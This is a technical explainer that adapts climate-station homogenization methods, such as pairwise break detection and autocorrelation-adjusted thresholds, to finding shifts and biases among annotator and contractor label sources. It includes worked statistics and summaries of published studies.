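Menne and Williams tested the algorithm on a real record from Chula Vista, California, comparing its monthly average maximum temperatures with those of nine highly correlated neighbours. The algorithm found two significant breaks. Station moves on 1 January 1982 and 25 April 1985 explain both. After correction, the major steps were gone from the difference series. The match is good evidence that the breaks were real, but it doesn't show that the algorithm can date a break to the day, because step 5 moves a detected date to a nearby recorded event.

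### How many breaks the algorithm finds

Researchers can rarely count the breaks missed in a real network, so Menne and Williams built artificial networks. They generated 1,000 groups of 21 series with an average correlation of about 0.7. Each series had 1,200 monthly values, to which they added between 0 and 10 steps at random dates. Roughly two-thirds of the steps were no larger than one standard deviation of the monthly values. The algorithm had no station histories. In a second set of simulations, they also added a gradual drift to about 60% of the series.

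| Simulation | Breaks found | False share of detections | Typical error in trend, before / after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 67.1% | 6.8% | 2.46 / 0.40 |
| Steps and drifts | 67.6% | 19.7% | 2.90 / 0.76 |

The trend errors are in standard deviations over the 100-year record. When the data contain only steps, these rates imply about 670 correct detections and 50 false ones for every 1,000 real breaks. Adding drifts raises the number of false detections to about 165. The algorithm often flagged the start or end of a drift as a step, and drifts lasting less than about two years were almost indistinguishable from steps.

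The algorithm missed a third of the breaks, but most of these were smaller than half a standard deviation, which limited the damage. In one group of series, it found 34 of 43 breaks, and six of the nine it missed were below 0.3 standard deviations. The largest missed break was a rise of 0.70 standard deviations that came ten months after an undetected fall of 0.45, so the two partly hid each other. A brief fault that soon corrects itself is therefore harder to detect than a lasting shift of the same size.

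In a separate simulation with 100 values per series and five faultless neighbours, the algorithm correctly identified 30% of steps of 0.5 standard deviations, 91% of steps of 1 standard deviation, and 99.9% of steps of 2 standard deviations. It often misclassified the small steps as slopes.

Drift also led to bad corrections in real records. At Cheesman, Colorado, the difference between the station's minimum temperatures and its neighbours' followed a sawtooth, with gradual changes that sometimes exceeded 4 °C in five years. The algorithm correctly identified steps with changing slopes, but it removed the steps and kept the slopes, which left a clearly unrealistic record. Menne and Williams inspected the corrected US records by eye and judged that 15–20% had implausible trends. They changed the algorithm so that it still used all five shapes to detect breaks but estimated every correction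 as a simple step. In the simulations with drifts, this change reduced the typical trend error from 0.76 to 0.49.

The simpler correction works because the estimated step absorbs much of the drift, which brings the station's long-term trend closer to its neighbours'. This suits someone studying the regional climate, but it is less useful to someone studying how a growing town warms its surroundings, because the correction removes part of that real local change. Correcting labels carries a similar risk, since a contractor who handles an unusual kind of request may label differently from the others for good reason, and removing the difference would erase real information.

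### Pairs or an averaged reference

Before the pairwise algorithm, climate scientists usually averaged several neighbours into one *reference series* and subtracted it from the target, which reduces noise. If each station's local variation has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of the others', the difference between the target and a single neighbour has variance $2\sigma^2$, while the difference between the target and the average of five neighbours has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/5 = 1.2\sigma^2$. A shift in the target is therefore about 29% larger relative to the standard deviation of the noise when the average is used.

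However, the neighbours have breaks too. If one of five neighbours shifts by 1 °C, the average shifts by 0.2 °C, and anyone who trusts the average will attribute that shift to the target. Menne and Williams measured the effect in groups of one target and five neighbours, each with 100 values. For a target without breaks, a result is correct if the method found none. For a target with breaks, the percentage is the share of breaks that the method dated to within two time steps.

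| Where the breaks were | Correct results, pairs / average | False share of detections, pairs / average |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 99.5% / 88.8% | — |
| Two in the target only | 44.0% / 55.4% | 5.6% / 21.0% |
| Two in each neighbour only | 95.2% / 0.0% | — |
| Two in every series | 37.3% / 50.3% | 8.5% / 46.0% |
| Up to six in every series | 31.6% / 45.4% | 7.0% / 41.0% |

When only the neighbours had breaks, the pairwise algorithm correctly found none in the target in 95.2% of groups. Comparing the target with the neighbours' average produced false breaks in every group, because the average contained all ten of the neighbours' breaks. When every series had up to six breaks, 41% of the detections made with the average were false, compared with 7% for the pairwise algorithm, but the average also found more of the real breaks (45.4% against 31.6%). It lost this advantage when the breaks were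 large. When the target had six breaks of two standard deviations and the neighbours had none, the pairwise algorithm found 84.6% of them and the average found 70.4%.

The better method therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer who would drop a contractor's labels after a detection has reason to prefer pairwise comparison, since a false alarm would throw away good data. If a detection only prompts someone to reread a sample of labels, the averaged reference may be the better choice despite its extra false alarms.

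The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged averaging, because the test assigned every detected break to the target station. Many current methods instead correct the neighbours, rebuild the average and repeat. In *Combination of Using Pairwise Comparisons and Composite Reference Series*, Domonkos (2021) concludes that pairwise comparison tends to give the most accurate regional trends and is better at identifying breaks that affect several stations at about the same time. In the later tests he reviews, methods that repeatedly improve an averaged reference recovered the history of individual stations more accurately. He acknowledges that the tested methods differ in other ways too, so the results do not isolate the effect of pairing.

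Domonkos combines the two approaches by first comparing pairs of stations and fixing the breaks this reveals, then searching for further breaks with an averaged reference. He reasons that pairs are noisier, so a break that shows up in them is probably real, and fixing it first keeps a similar break in the reference from hiding it.

### Why the algorithm wants seven neighbours

Using more neighbours partly makes up for the noise in each pair. If the test misses a break in one difference series, or gets its date wrong, each additional neighbour gives it another chance to detect the break correctly. In the simulations with up to six breaks per series, the share of breaks found by pairwise comparison rose steeply as neighbours were added. With seven neighbours, it matched the share found using an averaged reference, so the algorithm tries to keep at least seven available throughout a target's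 record.

The extra chances are not independent, because every comparison contains the same target. If all stations have equal and independent local variation, two difference series with a common target have a correlation of 0.5:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X-Y,\;X-Z)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)\,\operatorname{Var}(X-Z)}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = 0.5$$

An odd run of readings at the target station affects all of its comparisons, so adding neighbours doesn't remove its effect. Longer records also help. With ten neighbours, the algorithm found just under half of the breaks in series of 100 values, compared with 67% in series of 1,200, although the two sets of simulations also differed in other ways.

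The figure of seven neighbours is specific to these simulations, not a general minimum. The counting step can assign a break with as few as two. But many buyers of labels have only two or three contractors, so they may need to compare smaller units, such as teams or individual annotators, to get enough neighbours.

### When differences persist from month to month

The homogeneity test takes its threshold from random series in which each month is independent of the one before, but real differences between stations often persist. If one site stays wetter than its neighbour for a season, the difference may be unusual for several months in a row and may look like a shift. Labels can behave the same way, for example when a contractor spends several weeks on one difficult topic.

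Chan and colleagues describe this persistence, called autocorrelation, with a simple model:

$$x_t = \alpha x_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of one month's departure from average that carries over to the next, and $e_t$ is new random variation. Because of this persistence, the variance of a long segment's average is about $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ times what it would be if the months were independent, or 1.86 times for $\alpha = 0.3$. A threshold calculated as if the months were independent is therefore too low.

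Chan and colleagues added 8,142 breaks to artificial temperature records. They counted a break as found if the algorithm placed one within a year of it.

| Version of the algorithm | Persistence $\alpha$ | Breaks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6,334 | 573 |
| Original | 0.4 | 5,715 | 1,972 |
| Threshold adjusted for persistence | 0.4 | about 5,700 | about 1,040 |

Persistence more than tripled the original algorithm's false alarms. Chan and colleagues simulated 50,000 random series for each combination of series length and $\alpha$, and used the results to set the threshold. For series longer than 500 months, the threshold at $\alpha = 0.3$ was more than 1.7 times the threshold at $\alpha = 0$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the new thresholds removed 930 false alarms while losing almost no real breaks.

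A break can distort the estimate of $\alpha$ by making a series look persistent, since every month after an upward shift is high, like the month before it. The revised algorithm therefore estimates $\alpha$ in many short windows, most of which contain no break, and uses the median.

Chan and colleagues also built a version that replaces the homogeneity test. It searches for the set of break dates that best explains the whole series, rather than splitting the series step by step, and applies a penalty of $2\ln n$ for each break, where $n$ is the number of months. For 1,200 months, the penalty is about 14, so small shifts are rarely counted as breaks. On the artificial records, this version found 3% more breaks than the one with adjusted thresholds and gave 60% fewer false alarms, but it takes about 10 seconds for a series of 600 months, compared with 0.1 seconds.

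They also ran the correction step more than once. In tests on simulated climates, the original algorithm corrected only 55% of the breaks it had detected, because too few neighbours were free of breaks around the same date. Stations corrected in the first round can serve as neighbours for the rest in the next. On the real archive, the version with adjusted thresholds corrected 54,328 breaks in the first round and another 9,964 in the second.

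The detected breaks matched the available station histories better than chance. Chan and colleagues shuffled the recorded dates within each station to estimate how many would coincide with a detected break by luck. The real dates of station moves coincided with a break 15 percentage points more often than the shuffled dates did, and the real dates of instrument changes did so 11 points more often. The gain is modest, though many recorded changes may have been too small to affect the readings.

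Overall, the corrections raised the estimated warming trend over land since 1880 by 0.16 °C per century. In a given year, the two revised versions typically differed by 0.02 °C on the average for all land, and by 0.26 °C for individual regions about five degrees of latitude and longitude across. Errors in different places largely cancel in a global average, so agreement on the average is weak evidence that the correction at any one station is right.

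### Three methods on early records

The earliest records are the hardest to homogenize because stations were few and far apart. *Automated Homogenisation of Early Instrumental Temperature Data at the Global Scale* (Lundstad, Dobler and colleagues, 2026) applies three automatic methods to a collection of 3,632 temperature series that begins in 1658. One is the pairwise algorithm. Another is CLIMATOL, from the Spanish weather service, which uses averaged references and improves them over several rounds. The third, BART, automates a European method that previously relied on an expert's judgement.

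The pairwise algorithm found 2,676 breaks, CLIMATOL 3,186 and BART 14,851. The methods did not process quite the same data, since BART rejected about 20% of the series, many for being too short. The counts also depend on the chosen settings. Even so, they differ too much for the number of detected breaks to be a good estimate of how many faults a network has. BART may have caught small shifts that the others missed, or it may have produced many false alarms. The true breaks are unknown, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

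In France, where stations are dense, the choice of correction method hardly affected the average temperature. All three corrected datasets were 0.24–0.29 °C cooler than the original, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In South-East Asia, where stations are sparse, CLIMATOL's average was about 0.4 °C warmer than the other two, which were close to the uncorrected data.

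The other two methods gave results there that agreed with each other and not with CLIMATOL's, but the record from Jakarta shows that this is weak evidence against CLIMATOL. The original series jumps by about 1 °C around 1953, and Lundstad and colleagues link the jump to a documented move from the old observatory to another site. The jump is absent from CLIMATOL's version, so CLIMATOL appears to have corrected a real fault. One station can't show that its regional average is right, however.

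The methods also disagreed at isolated stations. At Funchal, on the Atlantic island of Madeira, the corrected readings typically differed from the originals by 0.53 °C with BART, 1.20 °C with the pairwise algorithm and 2.65 °C with CLIMATOL. Lundstad and colleagues attribute the large corrections there to complex local conditions and a lack of nearby stations. They found no method that did best in every region.

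## Preparing labels so that their sources can be compared

This procedure adapts homogenization, the method climate scientists use to compare weather stations, to compare label sources. Climate research on homogenization and machine learning research on annotators have developed separately, and no published study appears to have applied the method to preference or evaluation labels. The detection rates from simulated temperature records may therefore not hold for labels.

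The closest published work is about people who count sunspots, the dark areas on the Sun's surface. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2021) examines daily counts from 278 observatories between 1981 and 2019. Nobody knows the true counts, because telescopes differ and even experts sometimes disagree about which spots form a group. The team divided each observatory's count by a median for the whole network, which removes most of the Sun's own variation, and looked for ratios that moved away from their usual level and stayed there. They divided rather than subtracted because an observer who misses a tenth of the spots makes a larger error when there are more spots. The team found small, lasting shifts that earlier analyses had missed, and major deviations often came from the observer or the equipment. About 70% of the daily values were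 missing, so this kind of comparison can work with incomplete records.

### Records to keep

Each label needs a record of the item, the annotator, their team and contractor, the date and time, and the versions of the instructions and interface. Without dates, a developer can find a constant gap between two sources but not a change that began at a particular time. A developer who suspects a cause also has little to check it against without the version records.

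Public preference datasets rarely have all of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that they often include timestamps but do not reliably include annotator identifiers, and often lack logs of who received which tasks. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), which proposes a way to train language models on labels from biased annotators, describes MultiPref as one of the few public preference datasets that identify annotators. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between two AI responses, and its 227 annotators include both experts and crowd workers, with two of each judging every comparison. About 26% of the judgements were ties, and removing them leaves 30,847 judgements.

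*ResponseRank* (2025) lists further information recorded with each MultiPref judgement: separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, whether the preference was slight or clear, and the time spent. It doesn't mention dates, so anyone looking for breaks would first have to check whether the files contain dates.

PRISM, another public dataset, has the opposite gap. Its participants rated AI replies in their own conversations but not in one another's. The copy published as *prism alignment* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, does include a user identifier and a date and time. CIFAR-10H, the photograph dataset that Mou and colleagues examined, has labels from several people for the same photographs and records the order in which they gave them, but those labels are not preferences.

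| Dataset | Annotator identified | Time information | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (AI responses) | Yes | Time spent; no dates listed | 4 |
| PRISM (AI responses) | Yes | Date and time | 1 |
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | Yes | Order and response time | About 51 |

Even a rough date for each label can help reveal a change in how an annotator labels. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether certain phrases in research papers were annoying. Among phrases from 2026 papers, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which suggests a shift between sessions rather than gradual fatigue.

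The order of labels can also show changes that don't appear in averages. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches and measured how many identical labels they gave in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, which may mean that the annotators had begun to repeat labels without thinking. However, run length also depends on the mix of labels. Three equally common labels in random order give runs averaging 1.5, while a mix of 60%, 20% and 20% gives 1.8. Longer runs are therefore a reason to recheck the labels, but they don't prove fatigue.

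The rating scale needs a version number too, because changing its categories can shift the average rating. Human observers at US weather stations estimate how much of the sky is cloudy, and in July 1996 the country adopted an international reporting format with different categories. Free and Sun (2013), in *Time-Varying Biases in U.S. Total Cloud Cover Data*, found that average reported cloud cover then rose by 2–3% of the sky, with a statistically significant increase at 95 of 172 stations. To test whether the new categories could explain the rise, they sorted older civilian reports into them. This alone raised the average by 3.6% of the sky if "broken" cloud (five to seven eighths) was counted as seven eighths, but by only 0.7% if it was counted as six.

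Comparing neighbouring stations would probably not have revealed the problem, because the stations changed format together. A developer who replaces a five-point scale with a seven-point one, or changes how words such as "good" are converted to numbers, can create the same kind of break. A developer who keeps the original categories can undo the conversion later.

### Choosing the unit

A developer next decides whether to treat each person, team or contractor as one source. Smaller units locate a bias more precisely, but they may have too few labels in common to compare. In MultiPref, each annotator made about 184 judgements on average, including ties. Four people judged each of the 10,461 comparisons, which gives six pairs per comparison and 62,766 cases of two people judging the same item. That averages about 2.4 shared items for each of the 25,651 possible pairs of annotators, which is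 too few to compare two individuals directly. Experts and crowd workers, taken as two groups, share all 10,461 items. As an intermediate option, a developer could compare each annotator with the average of the other three people who judged the same items.

Large units have more data but dilute a bias that affects only some of their members, and opposite biases can cancel. Ferrara and colleagues built an artificial dataset of AI responses signed with names, and simulated 60 annotators in three groups of 20 with different biases about those names. When two responses differed only in whether the first name was typical of Black or white Americans, the three groups preferred the one with the Black-coded name about 91%, 41% and 71% of the time. The overall rate was 67%, even though the second group leaned the other way.

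A team's average can also change when nobody's judgement does. Suppose one annotator chooses the longer response 50% of the time and a colleague does so 70% of the time. If they split the work equally, the team's average is 60%. If the colleague takes on three quarters of the work, it rises to 65%. Giving each annotator the same total weight in every period removes this effect, but only if the records identify who made each label.

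It makes sense to compare labels at more than one level, such as by annotator and by contractor. A change in one person's habits is clearest in that person's labels. If new instructions slightly shift the labels of everyone at a contractor, the change is easier to see in the contractor's combined labels, where individual variation averages out. Pseudonyms are enough to tell annotators apart for these comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotator identifiers and estimates of a person's bias as personal data.

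### Choosing what to count

Preference datasets usually record whether the annotator chose the first or the second response. This helps detect a habit of picking whichever response appears first, but it hides biases about content. Suppose a contractor's annotators chose the longer response 55% of the time until June and 70% afterwards, and the interface put the longer response first in a random half of pairs. The share choosing the first response would be $0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 50\%$ before June and $0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 50\%$ after it, so the change would not show up in that share.

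The remedy is to recode each label by attribute, for example as 1 if the annotator chose the longer response and 0 if they chose the shorter one. This requires a rule for when two responses differ enough to count. Ferrara and colleagues called a MultiPref response long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. They also tried other thresholds:

| Minimum length ratio | Judgements that qualify | Log-odds that the longer response wins |
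|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 73% | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 58.7% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.05 |

At a length ratio of 1.5, the longer response won 73% of the time. The preference barely depends on the threshold, so a low threshold seems best here because it keeps more data. A developer should choose the rule before comparing sources, because trying several and keeping the most striking result produces false alarms. Longer responses may win partly because they are better, so the comparison should test whether one source chooses them more often than another on the same pairs.

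If one contractor's annotators call every close comparison a tie and another's always pick a side, removing ties leaves different sets of items for the two contractors. The share of ties is therefore worth comparing before removing any. Another option is to keep ties and code them as one half.

Scores and verdicts give two useful quantities. The average score, or the share of answers marked correct, shows whether a source is lenient overall. The difference between a source's average scores for long and short responses shows whether it favours length. If an annotator becomes more lenient towards everything, the overall average changes much more than the difference does. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* makes the same point about its own annotators, whose drift affected absolute rates more than comparisons between groups of items.

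#### Attributes nobody thought to test

Recoding can reveal only biases about attributes that someone has listed, and correcting a known bias does not correct the others. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only one of two planted biases in their training method, the method removed only part of that bias, and the other remained in the trained model.

A developer can test many attributes at once, but each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Testing each attribute at 0.25% brings that chance back to about 5%, but makes small biases harder to detect.

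Tracking how often two sources disagree, for any reason, on items they both labeled can catch changes that the listed attributes miss. If a contractor starts rewarding something unlisted, such as jokes, this rate will often rise even though the measurements for the listed attributes don't change. Reading a sample of the disagreements may then suggest what to add to the list. The check fails if a new cause of disagreement replaces an old one of about the same size.

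### Giving sources comparable items

The cleanest way to compare sources is to give them all the same items. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does this with a moderate amount of labeling. Ten physicians marked AI answers to 3,800 medical questions. All ten received the same 200 questions, and nine of them shared the other 3,600, with two physicians assigned to each question. Each of the nine therefore received 1,000 questions, 20% of which were common to everyone. The tenth physician settled disagreements on the 3,600 questions that were not common to everyone. The questions were presented in random order.

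Detecting breaks requires shared items that are spread over time. A common set that everyone labels in the first week can reveal constant gaps, but not a break that occurs in week six. Mixing some fresh shared items into every delivery works better. Annotators shouldn't be able to recognize these items, because they might take more care with items they expect someone to check.

To be compared, two sources need a chain of overlaps connecting them, but they don't need to share items with each other. If contractor A shares items with B, and B shares items with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, as long as B applied the same standard to both sets. If A and B share items, and C and D share others, but nothing links the two pairs, there is no way to calculate the gap between A and C. Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this for annotators' biases about an attribute.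 Their result requires the responses within each shared item to differ in that attribute, since a choice between two responses of equal length can't reveal a preference for length.

Giving annotators the same items twice can reveal changes within one source, but only with many repeats. In the study of annoying phrases, each annotator saw 80 hidden repeats. The annotator whose rate of "annoying" labels had jumped between batches changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to confirm a shift. Annotators may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide a shift.

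If the labels already exist and the sources never shared items, a developer has two weaker substitutes. One is to match items, for example by comparing contractors only on coding questions from the same week with responses from the same AI model. This assumes that the matched items are alike in every way that affects the labels. The assumption is reasonable if items were assigned to contractors at random, but much less safe if a contractor receives certain work because its staff are good at it. A change in the material given to one contractor can then look like a break in its labels.

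The other substitute is to train a model to predict how annotators would label each item, then subtract its prediction from the actual label. Suppose choosing the longer response is coded as 1 and choosing the shorter one as 0. If the model gives the longer response a 58% chance of winning, the remainder is 0.42 when the annotator chooses it and −0.58 when the annotator chooses the shorter one. A contractor's average remainder shows how much more or less often its annotators choose the longer response than the model predicts. Comparing contractors this way assumes that the model is equally accurate on each one's material. The model also shouldn't be trained on labels from the contractors under test, because it would then learn some of the bias it is meant to detect. It has to stay fixed as well, because an update would shift the remainders even if the annotators hadn't changed.

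Such a model will also have biases. Wu's experiment with swapped labels, for example, showed that random errors alone can make a reward model rely more on length. Using one model for all contractors and comparing their remainders cancels much of this bias if the contractors label similar material.

### The difference between two sources and its margin of error

When two sources label the same $n$ pairs, only their disagreements affect the gap between them. Let $b$ be the share of pairs where source 1 chose the longer response and source 2 the shorter, and $c$ the share where they did the reverse. The difference between their rates of choosing the longer response is

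$$D = b - c$$

Each pair contributes $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. The average contribution is $b - c$ and the average of its square is $b + c$, because both $+1$ and $-1$ have a square of 1. The variance of a single contribution is the average square minus the square of the average. If the pairs are independent, the variance of the difference is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}$$

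Suppose two contractors label the same 500 pairs, and contractor 1 chooses the longer response in 63% of them and contractor 2 in 55%. Only contractor 1 chooses the longer response in 16% of pairs ($b = 0.16$), and only contractor 2 does in 8% ($c = 0.08$). The difference between the contractors is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.24 - 0.0064)/500} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 points. The difference is 3.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

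If the contractors had labelled separate pairs, the variation between items would not cancel, and the standard error would be 3.1 points. With the same rates, the two designs compare as follows:

| Pairs labelled by each source | Standard error, same pairs | Standard error, separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |
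| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |

In this example, having the sources label the same items improves the comparison about as much as doubling the number of labels. The benefit grows as the sources agree more often, just as subtracting a neighbouring station's temperatures works better when the two stations are highly correlated. Fifty shared pairs a week are too few to detect a 5-point shift in any single week, but the break test may still detect it because it combines many weeks.

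Ordinary agreement figures can't reveal a lean, because agreement is $1 - (b + c)$, which ignores the direction of the disagreements. In the clinical study, a physician matched the majority of the other nine on 88.3% of answers on average and disagreed on 11.7%. A physician with that figure might be stricter than the majority on all of those 11.7%, or stricter on half and more lenient on the rest. The difference $D$ would be 11.7 points in the first case and zero in the second.

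Labels are rarely fully independent. MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons come from only 5,323 prompts, and one annotator's habits affect many labels. Because of this dependence, the formula makes the result look more certain than it is. A common solution is to resample whole prompts or whole annotators with replacement, recalculate the difference each time, and see how much it varies.

### Choosing neighbours

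Comparing each source with the ones that agree with it most gives the smallest standard error, but it can hide a bias that those sources share. Suppose contractors A and B both choose the longer response 65% of the time, while C chooses it 55% of the time. A will probably agree with B more often than with C. If a developer picks B as A's only neighbour for this reason, the difference between their rates of choosing the longer response is zero, and the comparison does not reveal A's lean towards length.

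*An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) compared people's markings on images and identified outliers by calculating how much each annotator differed on average from all the others. This method finds people who mark images unusually, but it also flags an annotator who is right when most others are wrong.

The pairwise algorithm for weather stations ranks a station's neighbours by how closely their month-to-month changes match its own. A developer could rank contractors the same way, using weekly changes in how often each contractor chooses the longer response. A bias that adds the same amount every week doesn't affect these changes, so two contractors wouldn't be ranked as close matches merely because they share it.

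This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If two contractors acquire the same bias in the same week, their changes match. A constant bias can also produce matching changes if the material varies. In weeks when the responses differ a lot in length, every contractor that favours longer responses will choose them more often. Short projects also contain too few changes to rank the contractors. Eight weekly averages give seven changes, and a correlation of 0.5 between two contractors' changes would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.9.

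For most labelling projects, the records are therefore a better guide than the correlations for choosing neighbours. Good neighbours label the same kind of material under the same instructions, but have different staff, managers, training sessions and AI tools, so they have little else in common that could bias them. Two contractors that hire from the same pool of freelancers are poor neighbours.

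Having several neighbours also matters. *Uncertainty quantification in sunspot counts* (2020) warns against using a single observatory as the reference for the whole network, because any fault there would appear as a fault in all the other observatories. Mathieu and colleagues instead built their reference from a group of observatories that stayed close to the network's median.

### Constant gaps

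A constant gap between two sources is stronger evidence of a fault in labels than in temperatures. A weather station that is always 2 °C cooler than its neighbour may simply stand on higher ground, and both thermometers can be right. Climate scientists therefore look for changes in the gap. Mathieu and colleagues likewise removed each observatory's long-term level before looking for shifts, because telescopes and counting methods differ.

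When two contractors judge the same responses under the same instructions, differences in the material can't explain a gap between their average labels. If the gap is too large to be chance, the contractors are applying different standards. The developer should therefore keep each source's average in the data and test it separately from changes over time. This matters most for a contractor that has been biased since its first delivery, because its labels may never change suddenly.

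A gap between contractors' labels doesn't show which contractor is wrong. With matched or predicted labels, a constant gap may also come from differences in the material the contractors labeled, so changes in the gap are usually safer evidence.

### A published comparison with an averaged reference

Philipp and colleagues used constant differences between labels on the same items to study AI graders. Nine AI models graded the answers the physicians had graded, marking each correct or incorrect, or declining to judge. Five of the models had also written the answers, so the team could test whether they favoured their own.

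For each answer $r$, the team took the score $S(A, r)$ from the grader under test, $A$, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. They then subtracted $\bar S_{\text{peer}}(r)$, the average score from graders outside $A$'s model family, and averaged the result over all the answers $R$ that $A$ had written:

$$\Delta(A) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[S(A, r) - \bar S_{\text{peer}}(r)\right]$$

If a grader accepts one of its own answers and three of four peers also accept it, that answer contributes $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. The team did the same calculation for answers by other models from the grader's family.

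| Answers graded | Graders more favourable than peers | Range when more favourable | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own | 4 of 5 | 7.9 to 16.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Another model in the same family | 5 of 6 comparisons | 4.0 to 11.5 points | −6.2 points |

All 11 confidence intervals excluded zero. Leaving other models from the grader's family out of the reference was sensible, because models from one family may share a preference for that family's style. If so, including them would have hidden part of the bias.

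The gaps are too large to ignore when two models have similar scores, but they don't measure favouritism alone. A grader that is lenient towards everyone would also score its own answers higher than its peers do. Calculating the same gap for answers by unrelated models would separate leniency from favouritism. If a grader scores its own answers 10 points higher than its peers do, and everyone else's 8 points higher, only 2 points depend on who wrote the answer.

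## Finding a shift and naming the source that caused it

This section uses a constructed example throughout. Five label sources, A to E, judge the same 400 pairs of responses every week for 20 weeks. Each source's weekly reading is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer response. All five start at 60%, and C's share rises to 68% from week 11.

Any two sources disagree on 30% of the pairs, or 120 a week. Until week 10, C chooses the longer response in 60 of its disagreements with A, and A does in the other 60. From week 11, C chooses it in 76 and A in 44. They still disagree on 120 pairs, so an ordinary agreement check would show no change, but the difference between the shares of all pairs in which C and A choose the longer response has risen from 0 to 8 percentage points.

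The weekly difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.30/400}$, or about 2.7 points, by the variance formula for shared items. C's own share would have a standard deviation of only 2.4 points if the developer drew every week's pairs from an unchanging pool. Subtraction therefore doesn't reduce the noise here, although it does for well-correlated weather stations. It still helps because it cancels changes in the material, such as the arrival of a new AI model whose long answers are better.

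The homogeneity test looks for the date that best divides a difference series into two levels. Its statistic is roughly the number of readings multiplied by the share of the variance that the two levels explain. For a shift of size $\Delta$ halfway through $n$ readings with noise $\sigma$, that gives

$$T_0 \approx n\,\frac{\Delta^2/4}{\Delta^2/4+\sigma^2} = 20\times\frac{16}{16+7.5}\approx 13.6$$

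The published 5% threshold for 20 readings is 7.09, so each pair that includes C should show a break almost every time.

Such thresholds come from simulation, because no simple formula gives them. Khaliq and Ouarda (2007), in *On the critical values of the standard normal homogeneity test (SNHT)*, calculated them for 108 series lengths, using 30 sets of a million random series for each. Rienzner and Ieva, in *Critical values improvement for the Standard Normal Homogeneity Test*, recalculated them and got closely matching values. Both studies assume independent, normally distributed noise of constant size. The noise in labels is not constant when deliveries vary in volume, since a week with 100 shared pairs is twice as noisy as one with 400. Rienzner and Ieva warn that such departures raise the number of false alarms.

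### Counting the pairs that break

Five sources form ten pairs. C appears in four breaking pairs and every other source appears in one, so the pairwise algorithm's counting rule identifies C as the source of the shift.

The four comparisons may not all date the break to the same week. The test tends to date it a week late if C's first biased week falls closer to the old level than to the new one. That takes a random error of more than 4 points in one direction, which has about a 7% chance of happening. Dating the break a week early is equally likely. Breaks a week or two apart should therefore count as the same break.

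The next step is to estimate the size of the shift. Suppose C's average differences from A, B, D and E rise by 7.0, 7.9, 8.5 and 9.3 points respectively, giving a median of 8.2. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. All four contain C's own random variation, so the median's standard error would stay near 0.9 points even with an unlimited number of neighbours. Close agreement among the four estimates can therefore make the result look more precise than it is.

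### When several sources shift together

Suppose other sources also rise by the same 8 points in the same week. The last two columns show how far the pooled share of all the labels is from its earlier level, first with every source included and then after the developer drops the sources identified using the count.

| Sources that rise | Counts for A, B, C, D, E | Sources named | Pooled error, all sources | Pooled error after dropping |
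|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 | C | 1.6 points | 0 |
| C and D | 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 | C and D | 3.2 points | 0 |
| C, D and E | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | A and B | 4.8 points | 8 points |
| B, C, D and E | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | A | 6.4 points | 8 points |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | 8 points | 8 points |

As in the weather-station example, the count identifies the sources that shifted only when they are a minority. If C, D and E shift together, it wrongly identifies A and B. Dropping A and B then makes the labels worse, because they were reducing the overall bias. Correcting them would be no better, because the climate convention of adjusting earlier readings to the latest level would lower their first ten weeks by 8 points and give their records the same false rise as the others.

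The method finds sources that depart from the largest group that moved together, even if that group is not a majority. If C rises by 8 points, D rises by 16 and E falls by 8, each of the three disagrees with all four other sources. Each therefore has a count of four disagreements, against three for A and B, and the procedure correctly names C, D and E even though they are a majority. Faulty sources are most dangerous when one cause moves them by the same amount, as a shared training session might.

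When the sources split evenly, the counts can't identify which ones shifted. If two of four sources shift together, every source has a count of two, and the choice depends on which one the program happens to list first. With only two sources, this problem always occurs. Tuomenvirta (2002), in *Homogeneity Testing and Adjustment of Climatic Time Series in Finland*, notes that a statistical test on two series can't determine which one needs correcting, so station records are needed to identify it.

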